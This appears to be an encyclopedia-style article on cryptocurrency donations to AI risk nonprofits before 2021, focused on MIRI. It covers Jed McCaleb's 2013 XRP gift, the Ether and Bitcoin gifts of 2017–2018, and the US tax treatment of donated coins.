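# Cryptocurrency wealth as a funding source for AI risk organizations before 2021

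## AI risk organizations, cryptocurrency and how a gift of coins works

Between 2013 and 2020, people who had grown rich from the cryptocurrencies XRP, Bitcoin and Ether became important donors to AI risk organizations, which are nonprofits that work mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. These organizations were so small that a single holder of coins could give one of them more than hundreds of ordinary supporters combined, and the value of such a gift could double or halve within months. The main recipient was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which also has the fullest public record because it has published its budgets and tax returns.

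### The recipients

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from the online chronology Timelines. The founders originally planned to build a "Friendly" AI themselves, with goals that would be good for people. For most of its first decade, the institute was better known for outreach. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning where the institute also found recruits. The institute took its present name on 30 January 2013. That April, its director announced that it would shift from public outreach to mathematical research on how to make a smarter-than-human system safe.

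The institute did all this on little money. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff in February 2011 and noted four full-time salaries of $36,000 to $80,000 and a fellowship programme that cost about $15,000 a month, presumably mostly for room and board. Tax filings reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $1.72 million and spending of $0.70 million in 2013. In 2014 the institute had eight employees. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* records revenue of $2.36 million and spending of $1.76 million in 2016, including about $1.15 million on research. The staff considered their biggest result that year to be "logical inductors", a framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

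Ordinary fundraising brought in sums on the same scale. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that the summer 2015 drive had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the largest total of any MIRI campaign up to then. The average was about $2,400 per donor. One gift of $1 million would have exceeded the drive's total by more than half and paid for nearly seven months of MIRI's work at its 2016 rate of spending, or seventeen months at its 2013 rate.

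Besides MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) worked on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI prominent among them. MIRI's donor list is the clearest evidence of cryptocurrency's reach among these organizations. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000 and describes five of them as Ether investors or creators of a cryptocurrency network. Some of that money came after 2020, so the list overstates how much cryptocurrency had contributed by then.

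### Three currencies and their prices

A cryptocurrency is a digital token. A network of computers records who owns it on a shared ledger, with no bank in charge. Anyone who knows the secret key to an address on the ledger can spend the coins there. The wealth of donors who were among the first holders depends on how cheaply they acquired their coins.

Bitcoin, the oldest of the three, started in 2009. People who run the computers that maintain its ledger receive new coins in return, a process called mining, so early users could collect bitcoins for little more than the price of electricity. XRP's creators instead issued the entire supply at the outset and kept part of it, which made them rich once a market formed. MIRI (2014) described Ripple as an online payments protocol and XRP as the currency its users spend to make transactions and open accounts, and ranked XRP second to Bitcoin in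 total market value at the time. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network that runs programs as well as processing payments. The project sold Ether to the public in 2014 for around 30 cents a coin and launched in 2015.

People on LessWrong heard about Bitcoin early. *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, written in January 2018, dates the site's first mention to early 2011, when one bitcoin cost 91 cents. One writer quoted in that discussion advised buying no more than ten. Ten would have cost about $9 and were worth $116,000 by the time of the *Autopsy*.

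Reports from those years give prices at other dates. Missouri Southern State University quoted prices in its advice on charitable gifts of Bitcoin, and Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, did so in a report on a newsroom that had begun to accept such gifts. Some entries in Timelines' *Timeline of cryptocurrency and philanthropy* give both the number of coins donated and their dollar value, so readers can calculate the price per coin.

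| Date | Currency | Price of one coin | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2011 | Bitcoin | $0.91 | *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* |
| March 2013 | Bitcoin | $50 | Missouri Southern State University |
| 3 December 2013 | Bitcoin | $1,056.53 | Poynter |
| 19 February 2014 | Bitcoin | about $690 | Timelines: 14.5 coins, about $10,000 |
| 18 May 2016 | Bitcoin | about $440 | Timelines: 25 coins, $11,000 |
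| December 2017 | Bitcoin | about $20,000 | Timelines: the peak |
| January 2018 | Bitcoin | about $11,600 | *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*: ten coins, $116,000 |
| January 2018 | Ether | about $1,240 | Timelines: 350 coins, about $434,000 |

Prices then collapsed. Bitcoin ended 2018 below $4,000 and Ether near $130. XRP fell from more than $3 in early January to about 35 cents at the end of the year. A year later, Bitcoin had recovered to roughly $7,200, while Ether was still near $130. At the end of 2020, Bitcoin was near $29,000 and Ether near $740, but XRP was only about 22 cents.

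### How a charity takes coins

The Singularity Institute began accepting Bitcoin when a coin was worth less than a dollar. The LessWrong post *Singularity Institute now accepts donations via Bitcoin* is undated, but a commenter valued 70 bitcoins at about $60, or 86 cents each, which suggests the first months of 2011. Another commenter doubted that Bitcoin would bring in significant revenue, at least in the short term. A third had received 0.05 bitcoin, worth about four cents, from a site that gave away samples, and donated it to the institute after finding no use for it.

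Several readers worried more about the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with its own lawyers, had accepted Bitcoin but stopped, mainly because of unsettled legal questions. The post *EFF stops accepting Bitcoins* urged the institute to suspend its own Bitcoin donations until someone resolved those questions. The EFF later resumed accepting Bitcoin.

The transfer takes a few minutes. GiveWell, which also accepts coins, asks the donor to fill in a form and then send the coins to an address it displays. The ledger shows addresses but not names, so GiveWell treats coins sent without the form as an anonymous gift for general use. Nobody can reverse a transfer, so coins sent to the wrong address are lost.

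Many charities use a payment company such as BitPay or Coinbase, which takes the coins from the donor and pays the charity in dollars, so the charity never holds the coins. EFF used BitPay this way and compared the arrangement to its policy of converting gifts of stock to cash on receipt. By 2014, MIRI was also directing Bitcoin donors to a BitPay link.

A charity that accepts the coins has to record their value. In March 2014, the US tax authority, the IRS (2014), told taxpayers in Notice 2014-21 to convert a currency that trades on an exchange into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of payment or receipt. This works well for a modest amount of Bitcoin but less well for a large block of a thinly traded coin, because selling the block may push the price down. After Jed McCaleb, a creator of Ripple, gave MIRI a large sum in XRP, MIRI wrote that the gift was hard to value and offered the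 exchange rate at the time of donation only as one possibility.

A donor who wants to deduct $250 or more needs a written acknowledgment from the charity, and for a deduction above $5,000 the charity generally signs the donor's Form 8283 as well. The IRS's FAQ explains that the signature confirms receipt and does not endorse the donor's valuation. For gifts of that size, Missouri Southern State University also advised an independent appraisal. The IRS's lawyers concluded that donors need an appraisal even though cryptocurrency has a public price, but they addressed the point directly only in a memorandum that the National Law Review dates to 10 January 2023. Before then, donors might reasonably have thought the public price made an appraisal pointless. The memorandum does not count as precedent, as Accounting Today's *IRS requires qualified appraisals for donating crypto to charity* notes.

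The charity then either sells the coins or holds them. Missouri Southern State University recommended selling on the next business day. A charity that disposes of the coins within three years must report the sale on Form 8282 and send the donor a copy. It also reports noncash gifts in its annual return. Holding the coins doesn't require Form 8282, but it exposes the charity to changes in their price. A charity that received a bitcoin on 3 December 2013 and kept it until the following March would have lost about two fifths of the gift's value. Some organizations took that risk deliberately. The Lifeboat Foundation (2013), a nonprofit concerned with existential risks in general, announced in March 2013 that it wanted most of its funding to come from currencies like Bitcoin. It was keeping its coins, then worth almost $40,000, as an endowment.

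### Why donors gave coins instead of cash

In its 2014 notice, the IRS decided that virtual currency is property and not money, so a person who sells coins at a profit owes tax on the gain, as with shares. The notice did not discuss donations, so advisers to charities reasoned by analogy. PG Calc's *Gifts of Virtual Currency Such as Bitcoin* concluded that the existing rules for gifts of property applied. The IRS did not publish its own list of answers until 9 October 2019, and it added the ones on charities' duties on 26 December, according to Proskauer's *IRS Issues New Guidance for Virtual Currency Donations*. Donors in 2017 and 2018 were therefore relying on general property law, and the IRS's answers later confirmed that it applied.

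Those rules favour appreciated assets, meaning property worth more than its owner paid for it. According to the IRS, a donor who gives coins to a charity has no taxable gain, and can generally deduct their full market value after holding them for more than a year. The charity is also exempt from tax when it sells the coins, so the profit is never taxed.

Suppose that in 2017 someone owned coins worth $100,000 that they had bought years earlier for $1,000. They also had enough other income in the top federal bracket, taxed at 39.6%, to use the whole deduction. The top rate on long-term gains was 23.8%, which included a 3.8% tax on investment income on top of the basic 20%. The example excludes state taxes.

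| | Gives the coins | Sells them and gives what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the $99,000 gain | $0 | $23,562 |
| Charity receives | $100,000 | $76,438 |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | $39,600 | $30,269 |

Giving the coins directly, rather than selling them and donating the proceeds, leaves the charity $23,562 better off and the donor $9,331 better off, both at the government's expense. A holder who sold the coins and kept the money would have $76,438 after tax. Giving the coins away forgoes that sum but saves $39,600 in tax, so putting $100,000 in the charity's hands costs the donor $36,838, or 37 cents per dollar. Selling first raises the cost to 60 cents per dollar. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Gift of Cryptocurrency* uses the same 23.8% rate to show its donors that, on a $10,000 gift containing $9,000 of profit, giving coins instead of cash saves an extra $2,142.

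Some limits on the deduction affect the newly rich most. Someone who has held coins for a year or less can deduct only the purchase price or the market value, whichever is lower. In the example, this would reduce the deduction to $1,000 and the saving to $396. This rule applied to anyone who bought Ether in January 2017 and gave it away that May.

The deduction was also limited by the donor's income. A donor of appreciated property to a public charity could deduct no more than 30% of adjusted gross income in one year, compared with 50% for cash under the 2017 rules, and could carry the excess forward for five years. Someone with $200,000 of income and a fortune in unsold coins could deduct $60,000 of the $100,000 gift in the first year and the rest later. The tax advantage also requires the donor to be a US taxpayer and have a receipt. MIRI sent receipts only for non-anonymous gifts, although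 a donor can be anonymous to the public and still known to the charity.

### The tax law of December 2017

On 22 December 2017 President Trump signed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which lowered the top income tax rate from 39.6% to 37% from 1 January 2018. For a donor taxed at the top rate, a fully deductible $100,000 gift saved $39,600 in tax if made by 31 December 2017 and $37,000 if made the next day.

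The change could be proportionally much larger for donors of smaller sums. US taxpayers can either take a flat standard deduction or itemize their actual deductions, and only those who itemize save tax by giving. The law raised the standard deduction for a married couple from $12,700 to $24,000 and capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. A couple with $10,000 in state taxes and a $5,000 gift had reason to itemize in 2017, but the same gift would have saved them no tax in 2018.

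Large holders of coins stood to lose less from the new tax law than from a fall in the market. The lower rate cost them 2.6% of a gift's value, whereas Bitcoin lost about two fifths of its price between its December peak and the writing of the *Autopsy* in January. Many had also sold some coins during the year and wanted a deduction to set against the profit in the same tax year. These were all reasons to give in the last weeks of December, and their effects can't be separated using donation totals. Fidelity Charitable, which holds donors' gifts in accounts from which they later recommend grants, received $69 million of cryptocurrency from 169 donors in 2017, according to Timelines. MIRI had set its own annual appeal to close at midnight on 31 December, and it had passed its third and final target by the 27th, according to an update to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

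## Jed McCaleb's XRP gift to MIRI, 2013–2014

In late 2013, Jed McCaleb, one of the creators of XRP, donated some of the currency to MIRI. MIRI valued the gift at $525,000, which made it the largest single donation it had received up to then, and soon began to sell the coins. If MIRI had kept them all until January 2018, they would have been worth at least $75 million.

### A founder's personal gift

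McCaleb had created eDonkey, one of the largest file-sharing networks of its time, and then Mt. Gox, a trading site for *Magic: The Gathering Online* cards that he turned into the first exchange between bitcoins and dollars. He sold Mt. Gox in 2011. That year he began developing the XRP ledger with David Schwartz and Arthur Britto, according to Ripple's account of its history in *The Stand is Finally Out of Tacos*. The software generated 100 billion XRP at launch and allowed no more. In September 2012 McCaleb, Britto and Chris Larsen formed the company now known as Ripple. The ledger's founders gave the company 80 billion XRP, and McCaleb, Britto and Larsen kept the other 20 billion. McCaleb's share was 9 billion, according to The Block's *Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb has sold over $175 million worth of XRP* (2020). He left his main role at the company in July 2013 but stayed on as a director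 for a time, and in 2014 he co-founded Stellar, a rival payment network.

In late 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided that the institute should accept XRP as well as Bitcoin, and he asked McCaleb for technical advice. McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some. "I didn't know at the time he was a fan of MIRI's research," Muehlhauser said in CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. MIRI had neither asked for the donation nor budgeted for it. McCaleb remained a supporter and had become an adviser to the institute by the time he wrote *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for a later fundraiser, in which he described organizations like MIRI as a safeguard on a powerful technology.

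McCaleb gave the XRP himself, and the company Ripple had no recorded part in the gift. The gift is easy to mistake for the company's because many people called both the currency and the company "Ripple", and MIRI later wrote of "a single Ripple donation from Jed McCaleb". MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits McCaleb with $773,137 over the years, including any matching funds his gifts attracted, and lists no gift from the company. It includes only donors of $5,000 or more who agreed to be named, so an anonymous gift from the company is possible, though none is documented.

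### How many coins he gave

CoinDesk valued the gift at roughly $500,000 and XRP at about $0.02, which implies some 25 million coins. McCaleb probably gave more, because CoinDesk used the gift's value on the day of the donation but the price of XRP on the day it wrote the article, after XRP had risen sharply.

A footnote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) allows a better estimate of the number of coins. It says XRP was still trading above its donation-day price on 27 March 2014. CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2014) lists XRP at $0.007922 on 2 April, down 36.14% in seven days, which puts the 26 March price at about $0.0124. If the donation-day price was lower than that, McCaleb's $525,000 gift was at least 42 million XRP.

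MIRI's early sales fit the larger figure of 42 million XRP. By 27 March it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000. That works out to an average of 2.2 cents per coin if it started with 42 million, which is close to the price in CoinDesk's article, or 3.6 cents if it started with 25 million. A gift of 42 million coins would have been about half of one percent of McCaleb's original 9 billion.

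MIRI said the gift was hard to value because the currency was volatile. The small size of the market added to the difficulty. On 2 April 2014, traders exchanged about $307,000 worth of XRP in 24 hours. At that day's price, 42 million coins were worth about $333,000, so selling them all at once would have exceeded that day's trading volume.

The gift was very large for MIRI, which later calculated that it made up 33% of its contributions for 2013. That percentage matches MIRI's fundraising year, which ran from March 2013 through February 2014 and brought in about $1.57 million, excluding donated services. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 that year, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000. All other individual donors gave a total of $690,000, including employer matching. MIRI reported that its funding had grown by about 75% over 2012. Without McCaleb's gift, it would have grown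 by about 17%.

### The plan for the coins, and the offer to supporters

MIRI announced that it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that the institute was converting some of it to dollars and Bitcoin, keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment, and selling some to supporters.

Only dollars protected an organization from a fall in cryptocurrency prices. Bitcoin was larger and more liquid than XRP, but the two tended to fall together. In the week to 2 April 2014, XRP lost 36% of its price, Bitcoin 24%, and Litecoin, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, 29%. An organization that swapped XRP for Bitcoin depended less on the fortunes of one company but still couldn't rely on the money for salaries.

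The offer to supporters is harder to defend. MIRI made it in a blog post titled "Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?", which asked readers to contact a member of staff. MIRI quoted at length from a blog that described XRP's advantages, including a built-in use that Bitcoin lacked, and linked to a page where readers could open a Ripple wallet. The post did not include a price or a warning that XRP might lose value.

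MIRI was thus recommending to its donors an asset that it had just judged too risky to hold in large amounts. It stood to gain from the sales and hoped to enlarge the Ripple network, which would have supported the value of the coins it kept. Its supporters trusted it, and many had found MIRI by reading about careful reasoning, so they took its recommendation more seriously than an ordinary advertisement.

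Buying XRP was also a poor way to help MIRI. A supporter who bought $1,000 worth of coins at the market price gave MIRI little more than it could have got by selling them on an exchange, though it did avoid the effect of a large sale on the price. Donating the $1,000 would have left MIRI with both the money and the coins. In MIRI's favour, it stated openly why it was selling, and it planned to share the risk by keeping some XRP. It did not report how much of the $227,000 came from supporters, so the harm may have been small.

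Someone who bought XRP at 2 cents in early 2014 had lost 60% by 2 April and more than 80% by late May. A buyer who held until January 2018 would have made 150 times their money, but neither side could have known that at the time, so it doesn't make the offer any better.

The legal position of XRP sales was uncertain too. The US government found that the company behind Ripple had sold XRP without registering as a money services business with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, and had lacked an effective programme against money laundering (US Department of Justice, 2015). The case did not concern MIRI, and a charity selling one gift is in a different position from a company distributing a currency. But it shows that selling XRP in those years raised legal questions that a short blog post could not settle.

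### The fall of May 2014

At the end of March, MIRI still thought it "quite plausible" that the coins would eventually bring in $525,000 or more. It had collected $227,000, so it needed another $298,000 from the remaining three quarters of the coins. If the original gift was 42 million XRP, those coins had to sell for an average of about 0.95 cents each. By 2 April, when MIRI published the $525,000 estimate, the price had already fallen to 0.79 cents.

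McCaleb caused the next fall in price when he announced on a Ripple forum in May 2014 that he would sell his remaining XRP. He added that he had already given some to charity. The price dropped by at least 40% on each of the three largest XRP exchanges, according to CoinDesk's *Price of Ripple Plummets as Co-Founder Plans 9 Billion XRP Selloff*. Bank Innovation (2014) recorded a drop of 65% in 24 hours, to $0.003516. At that price, three quarters of 42 million coins were worth about $111,000. MIRI may have sold some of them by then, but whatever it still held lost more than half its value.

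Accepting coins from a founder is particularly risky because the founder's own sales can lower their price. McCaleb owned more XRP than was then in public circulation, which CoinMarketCap put at 7.8 billion in April 2014, so traders had good reason to fear his sales. Later that year, he reached an agreement with Ripple that limited how fast he could sell. He began selling in small lots in the second quarter of 2016 and had sold more than $175 million worth by 2020, according to The Block.

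### What the tax returns show

MIRI's return for 2014, which Siviq reproduces, is consistent with the sale of nearly all the XRP that year. On the balance sheet, "other securities", meaning investments that are not publicly traded, fell from $512,105 at the start of 2014 to $13,996 at the end. Over the same period, publicly traded securities rose from none recorded to $1,434,324.

The notes reproduced with the return do not mention XRP, so the link is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The opening figure is close to the $525,000 at which MIRI had valued the gift, and the amount on the line fell in the year when MIRI was selling. But the line may also have included Bitcoin or other assets, and MIRI may have sold a few of McCaleb's coins before the year began.

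The investment result is harder to connect to the gift. MIRI reported a net investment loss of $117,755 for 2014, with $11,574 in ordinary income offsetting part of a $129,329 loss on securities. It had sold securities for $871,600 that it carried at a cost of $1,000,929. That cost is about twice the opening value of "other securities", so MIRI must have sold other investments as well, and the return does not show how much each contributed to the loss. MIRI also switched from cash to accrual accounting that year, which makes the 2013 and 2014 figures less comparable.

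MIRI's 2013 tax return lists a gain of $365,806 on sales of assets, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*. XRP can explain at most about $96,000 of this. By March 2014, MIRI had sold XRP for a total of $227,000, and those coins had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave them.

A rough estimate from these figures assumes that XRP caused the entire loss on securities in 2014 and that MIRI sold almost all its coins by December. MIRI would then have collected about $400,000 if it made all the sales in 2014, or about $490,000 if it sold the first quarter of the coins in 2013. If other investments caused part of the loss, it collected more. MIRI therefore probably received most of the $525,000, despite the collapse in May.

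MIRI does not seem to have held on to the "significant chunk" it meant to keep. The return that Siviq reproduces lists only $20,079 in "other securities" at the end of 2015. MIRI's gains on asset sales were $19,165 in 2017 and $13,367 in 2018, so there is no sign that it sold a large block of XRP near the peak.

### What the coins would have been worth

The table below values the whole gift at later prices, using two estimates of its size: the 25 million coins implied by CoinDesk's figures and the more likely 42 million. The price for late May 2014 is near that year's low. The later prices come from CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2015), CoinDesk's *Ripple's XRP Token Sets All-Time Price High Above $3* (2018) and CoinTracking's *Ripple (XRP)*.

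| Date | Price of one XRP | 25 million XRP | 42 million XRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | $0.02 | $500,000 | $840,000 |
| 2 April 2014 | $0.0079 | $198,000 | $333,000 |
| Late May 2014 | $0.0035 | $88,000 | $148,000 |
| 3 December 2015 | $0.0043 | $107,000 | $179,000 |
| 3 January 2018 | $3.00 | $75 million | $126 million |
| End of 2020 | $0.22 | $5.5 million | $9.2 million |

MIRI spent about $23.9 million from 2014 to 2020. Even the lower estimate for January 2018 is three times that amount.

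Nearly all of the gain came in the fourth year. Korosec (2017), in *The Rise of Ripple*, reported that XRP had risen 28,000% since January and stood at $1.85 on 29 December, which implies a price of about two thirds of a cent at the start of the year. If MIRI had held its 42 million coins for the first three years, they would have been worth about $277,000 at that price, roughly half their value when MIRI received them. XRP first passed $1 on 21 December 2017 and reached $3 less than two weeks later, shortly before the crash of 2018. To collect close to $75 million, MIRI would have had to hold the coins through the long slump and then sell within a few weeks.

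MIRI also had to cover staff pay and benefits, which came to $496,830 in 2014, slightly less than its valuation of the gift. At the late May price, the entire gift would have covered between two and four months of those costs. MIRI had said that the donation, together with its recent fundraiser, should let it hire the beginnings of a full-time research team, and it took on two new research fellows during 2014. Such hires also helped it raise money. When MIRI surveyed donors who had given more than $3,000 in 2013, about half of the roughly 35 who replied said they were excited about its new focus on technical research.

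Because a charity owes no tax when it sells donated coins, keeping them is much like receiving cash and buying coins with it. Few of MIRI's donors would have wanted it to spend $525,000 on XRP in early 2014. Nothing then indicated that XRP was the currency to choose. Peercoin and Nxt ranked just below it in April 2014, and neither was still among the five largest by December 2015. Auroracoin, in seventh place, had lost 69% of its price in a week. Judging the sale by XRP's later price means choosing XRP from that list with hindsight.

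The case for keeping a small part of the gift is stronger. MIRI held about $1.25 million in cash and savings at the start of 2014, enough for nearly sixteen months at that year's rate of spending, so it could have afforded to lose a tenth of the gift. By the lower estimate, a tenth was 2.5 million XRP, worth $50,000 in early 2014. It would have been worth $7.5 million at the January 2018 peak, more than MIRI's revenue for 2017, and $550,000 at the end of 2020.

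## The Ether and Bitcoin gifts to MIRI in 2017 and 2018

MIRI had sold nearly all of McCaleb's XRP well before the 2017 boom, so it gained from the boom mainly through donors who had kept their own coins. In 2017 and 2018 it received at least $3.6 million in cryptocurrency, about seven times the value it had assigned to McCaleb's gift. Two anonymous Ether investors and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave about three quarters of that amount.

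### The first anonymous investor, May 2017

On 30 May 2017, an investor in Ether gave MIRI $1.01 million. In *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017), MIRI called the gift a surprise and the largest single donation it had received. MIRI has never published the donor's name. According to ProPublica, MIRI received $2.28 million in contributions in 2016, so the gift equaled 44% of the previous year's total.

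MIRI counted the donor as an international supporter. The share of its contributions from outside the United States rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, and MIRI attributed most of the rise to this gift. The donor would therefore have gained nothing from the US tax deduction for appreciated assets unless they also paid US tax.

The gift remained MIRI's largest until October, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid MIRI $1.25 million. By the start of its December fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million that year, passing its $3 million goal. The anonymous investor and Open Philanthropy had supplied 72% of that.

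### The December 2017 fundraiser

MIRI wanted to hire about ten researchers, mostly software engineers, over the next two years, and set three fundraising targets. With $625,000, it could hire as planned in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop hiring in 2019. With $850,000, it could carry out the whole plan and roughly double its research staff. With $1.25 million, it could hire faster than planned and offer higher salaries to the best candidates.

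To calculate these targets, MIRI (2017) assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive before 2019 would come during the campaign. It excluded large surprise gifts because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It also suggested that long-time donors might look at other projects that year, since its reserves were more solid than in the past.

Bitcoin holders made the largest early gifts in December 2017, when Bitcoin's price peaked at about $20,000. MIRI reported in *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) that 137 donors had given $697,638 by 14 December, 76% of it in cryptocurrency. Christian Calderon, whom MIRI described as a cryptocurrency enthusiast, gave more than half of the total, $367,575 in Bitcoin. Marius van Voorden, an early Bitcoin investor, gave $59,251. MIRI had just passed its first target, but would have been only about halfway there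 without Calderon's gift.

Calderon does not seem to have given again. Calderon's total in MIRI's list of top contributors, which runs to April 2026, is $367,574, within a dollar of the December gift. Van Voorden's total is $71,461, including about $12,000 from other gifts and any matching funds.

The same December update announced a challenge in which three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, would match donations to MIRI and nine other charities dollar for dollar, up to $1 million in total. The limit had grown to $2 million by 27 December. The players ran the challenge with Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money for charity among poker players. MIRI was the only one of the ten charities concerned with global catastrophic risk, and the others worked on global health and poverty, animal welfare or criminal justice.

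A supporter who gave MIRI $1,000 brought it $2,000, until the match reached MIRI's cap of $300,000, which it did within two weeks. The players paid in Bitcoin, which MIRI valued at $295,899 in its review of the year. A small move in Bitcoin's price could explain the difference of about $4,000. The donors at least influenced which of the ten charities received the money, even if the players intended to give it away in any case. Without these donations, the players would probably have paid the $300,000 to other charities or kept it.

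Buterin gave last and gave the most, donating Ether worth $763,970 near the end of the campaign. MIRI ranked this as the third-largest single contribution in its history. Its review of the year gives the amount as $764,970, so one of the two figures is presumably a typing error. Donors had probably used up the poker players' matching money by then, so his gift is unlikely to have attracted any more of it.

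The campaign raised $2,504,625, twice the highest target, from 358 donors. In its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI counted 341 donors, perhaps because it was still processing late gifts. The table below breaks down the total using MIRI's published amounts.

| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, in Ether | $763,970 | 31% |
| 42 donors of $5,000 to $50,000 | $631,595 | 25% |
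| Christian Calderon, in Bitcoin | $367,575 | 15% |
| The poker players' match, in Bitcoin | about $300,000 | 12% |
| 75 donors of $500 to $5,000 | $113,556 | 5% |
| BERI | $100,000 | 4% |
| Marius van Voorden, in Bitcoin | $59,251 | 2% |
| Smaller gifts and other money | about $169,000 | 7% |

MIRI reported that 66% of the campaign's money, or about $1.65 million, came in cryptocurrency. Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the three poker players gave $1.49 million of this, which was nine tenths of the cryptocurrency and 59% of the whole campaign. Other donors gave about $170,000 in cryptocurrency.

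The remaining 34% was in ordinary money and came to about $850,000, which was MIRI's second target. Without the cryptocurrency gifts, the campaign would still have raised roughly enough for the two-year hiring plan. It might have raised more, since some cryptocurrency donors would presumably have given dollars instead.

MIRI also had more regular supporters than before. Apart from Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden, BERI and the match, about 350 donors gave $914,000, an average of about $2,600 each. In the record drive of summer 2015, 263 donors had given an average of $2,400. The 42 donors who now gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed almost exactly as much as the whole 2015 drive had raised.

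The 66% figure counts gifts made in cryptocurrency, whether or not the donor's wealth came from it. Smith and the Crowleys played poker for a living, and MIRI did not say whether they had made large profits on their coins or had recently bought them with other money. If their match is not counted as cryptocurrency, the share falls to 54%. But the 66% also excludes donations from any supporters who sold coins at a profit and gave the dollars.

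MIRI seems to have sold most of the coins quickly. The balance sheet that Siviq reproduces lists $314,985 in "other securities" at the end of 2017. MIRI had probably recorded its XRP on the same line four years earlier. Even if the whole amount was cryptocurrency, it was only about an eighth of what MIRI had received during the year. The line was about $20,000 at the end of 2015, and adding the poker players' $295,899 match gives about $316,000. MIRI may therefore still have held the match on 31 December 2017, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

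### Cryptocurrency's share of the whole year

The 66% applies only to the December campaign. MIRI raised $5,849,500 over the whole of 2017 and said about 42% of it was cryptocurrency. The yearly share is lower because most of the money in the other eleven months was not cryptocurrency. MIRI raised about $3.34 million in those months, and the anonymous investor's $1.01 million made up 30% of it.

| Period | Total raised | Reported share in cryptocurrency | Approximate amount |
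|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 fundraiser | $2,504,625 | 66% | $1.65 million |
| All of 2017 | $5,849,500 | about 42% | $2.46 million |
| 2018 fundraiser | $951,000 | about 6% | $57,000 |
| All of 2018 | just over $5.1 million | 23% | $1.17 million |

MIRI's percentage for cryptocurrency gifts in 2017 is probably a little low. The $1.01 million from May and the $1.65 million from December add up to $2.66 million, or more than 45% of the year's total. MIRI did not explain the difference. It may have counted only the four largest cryptocurrency gifts, listed beside the percentage, which add up to $2.44 million, or 42%. It may also have recorded some of December's gifts in January.

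By either estimate of its cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI would have had its best fundraising year to date without them. It calculated that its other contributions came to about $3.4 million, 1.5 times its 2016 total. The higher estimate leaves about $3.2 million, or 1.4 times the 2016 total.

Much of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $1.25 million in 2017, up from $500,000 in 2016. Excluding its grants and cryptocurrency, contributions grew from about $1.8 million to between $1.9 million and $2.15 million, or roughly 10% to 20%. This slightly understates the growth, because the 2016 figure still includes any cryptocurrency donated that year. The number of contributors rose faster, by 38% to 745. With the larger grant and the gifts from the cryptocurrency boom, MIRI's total income more than doubled.

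### The second anonymous investor, 2018

In its summer 2018 update, MIRI announced a $1.02 million gift from a donor in Canada it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". The gift was about $10,000 larger than the first investor's gift of May 2017, making it the largest single donation MIRI had received from an individual.

The donor gave through Rethink Charity Forward, a Canadian organization that had recently set up a fund to give MIRI's supporters in Canada a tax advantage unavailable for direct gifts. MIRI had been working on such arrangements for foreign donors since late 2016, before the first anonymous investor appeared.

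MIRI did not publish the number of coins or the date the donor sold or donated them. Ether traded at about $1,240 in January 2018 and had fallen to a little under $300 by mid-August, so a gift of $1.02 million could have taken anywhere from fewer than 1,000 coins to roughly 3,500, depending on the date.

This $1.02 million gift made up most of MIRI's cryptocurrency income in 2018. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million that year and reported that 23% of it, or about $1.17 million, was cryptocurrency. Other donors therefore gave about $150,000 in cryptocurrency, compared with at least $1.4 million from donors other than the largest in 2017.

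The subtraction assumes that MIRI counted the gift as cryptocurrency even though it arrived through the Canadian fund. MIRI's 2018 tax return supports this assumption, because it lists only $208,943 in noncash gifts from all donors. MIRI could not have reached 23% without including a large gift that it had received as cash. The Canadian fund presumably sold the Ether before sending MIRI the money.

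The tax return may also show where the other $150,000 came from. Most of the noncash total consists of 135 gifts of "miscellaneous securities", worth $189,003 in all, or about $1,400 each. If these were coins, they would account for the rest of the year's cryptocurrency, because MIRI's 23% is a rounded figure and the true remainder could be close to $190,000. Roughly a third of this remainder came from the year-end campaign. In *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), MIRI said that cryptocurrency holders contributed about 6% of the campaign's total, which is some $57,000.

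Without Investor #2, cryptocurrency would have made up about 4% of MIRI's income in 2018, rather than the reported 23%. The reported share mostly reflects one person's decision, so it is weak evidence of how holders in general responded to the fall in prices.

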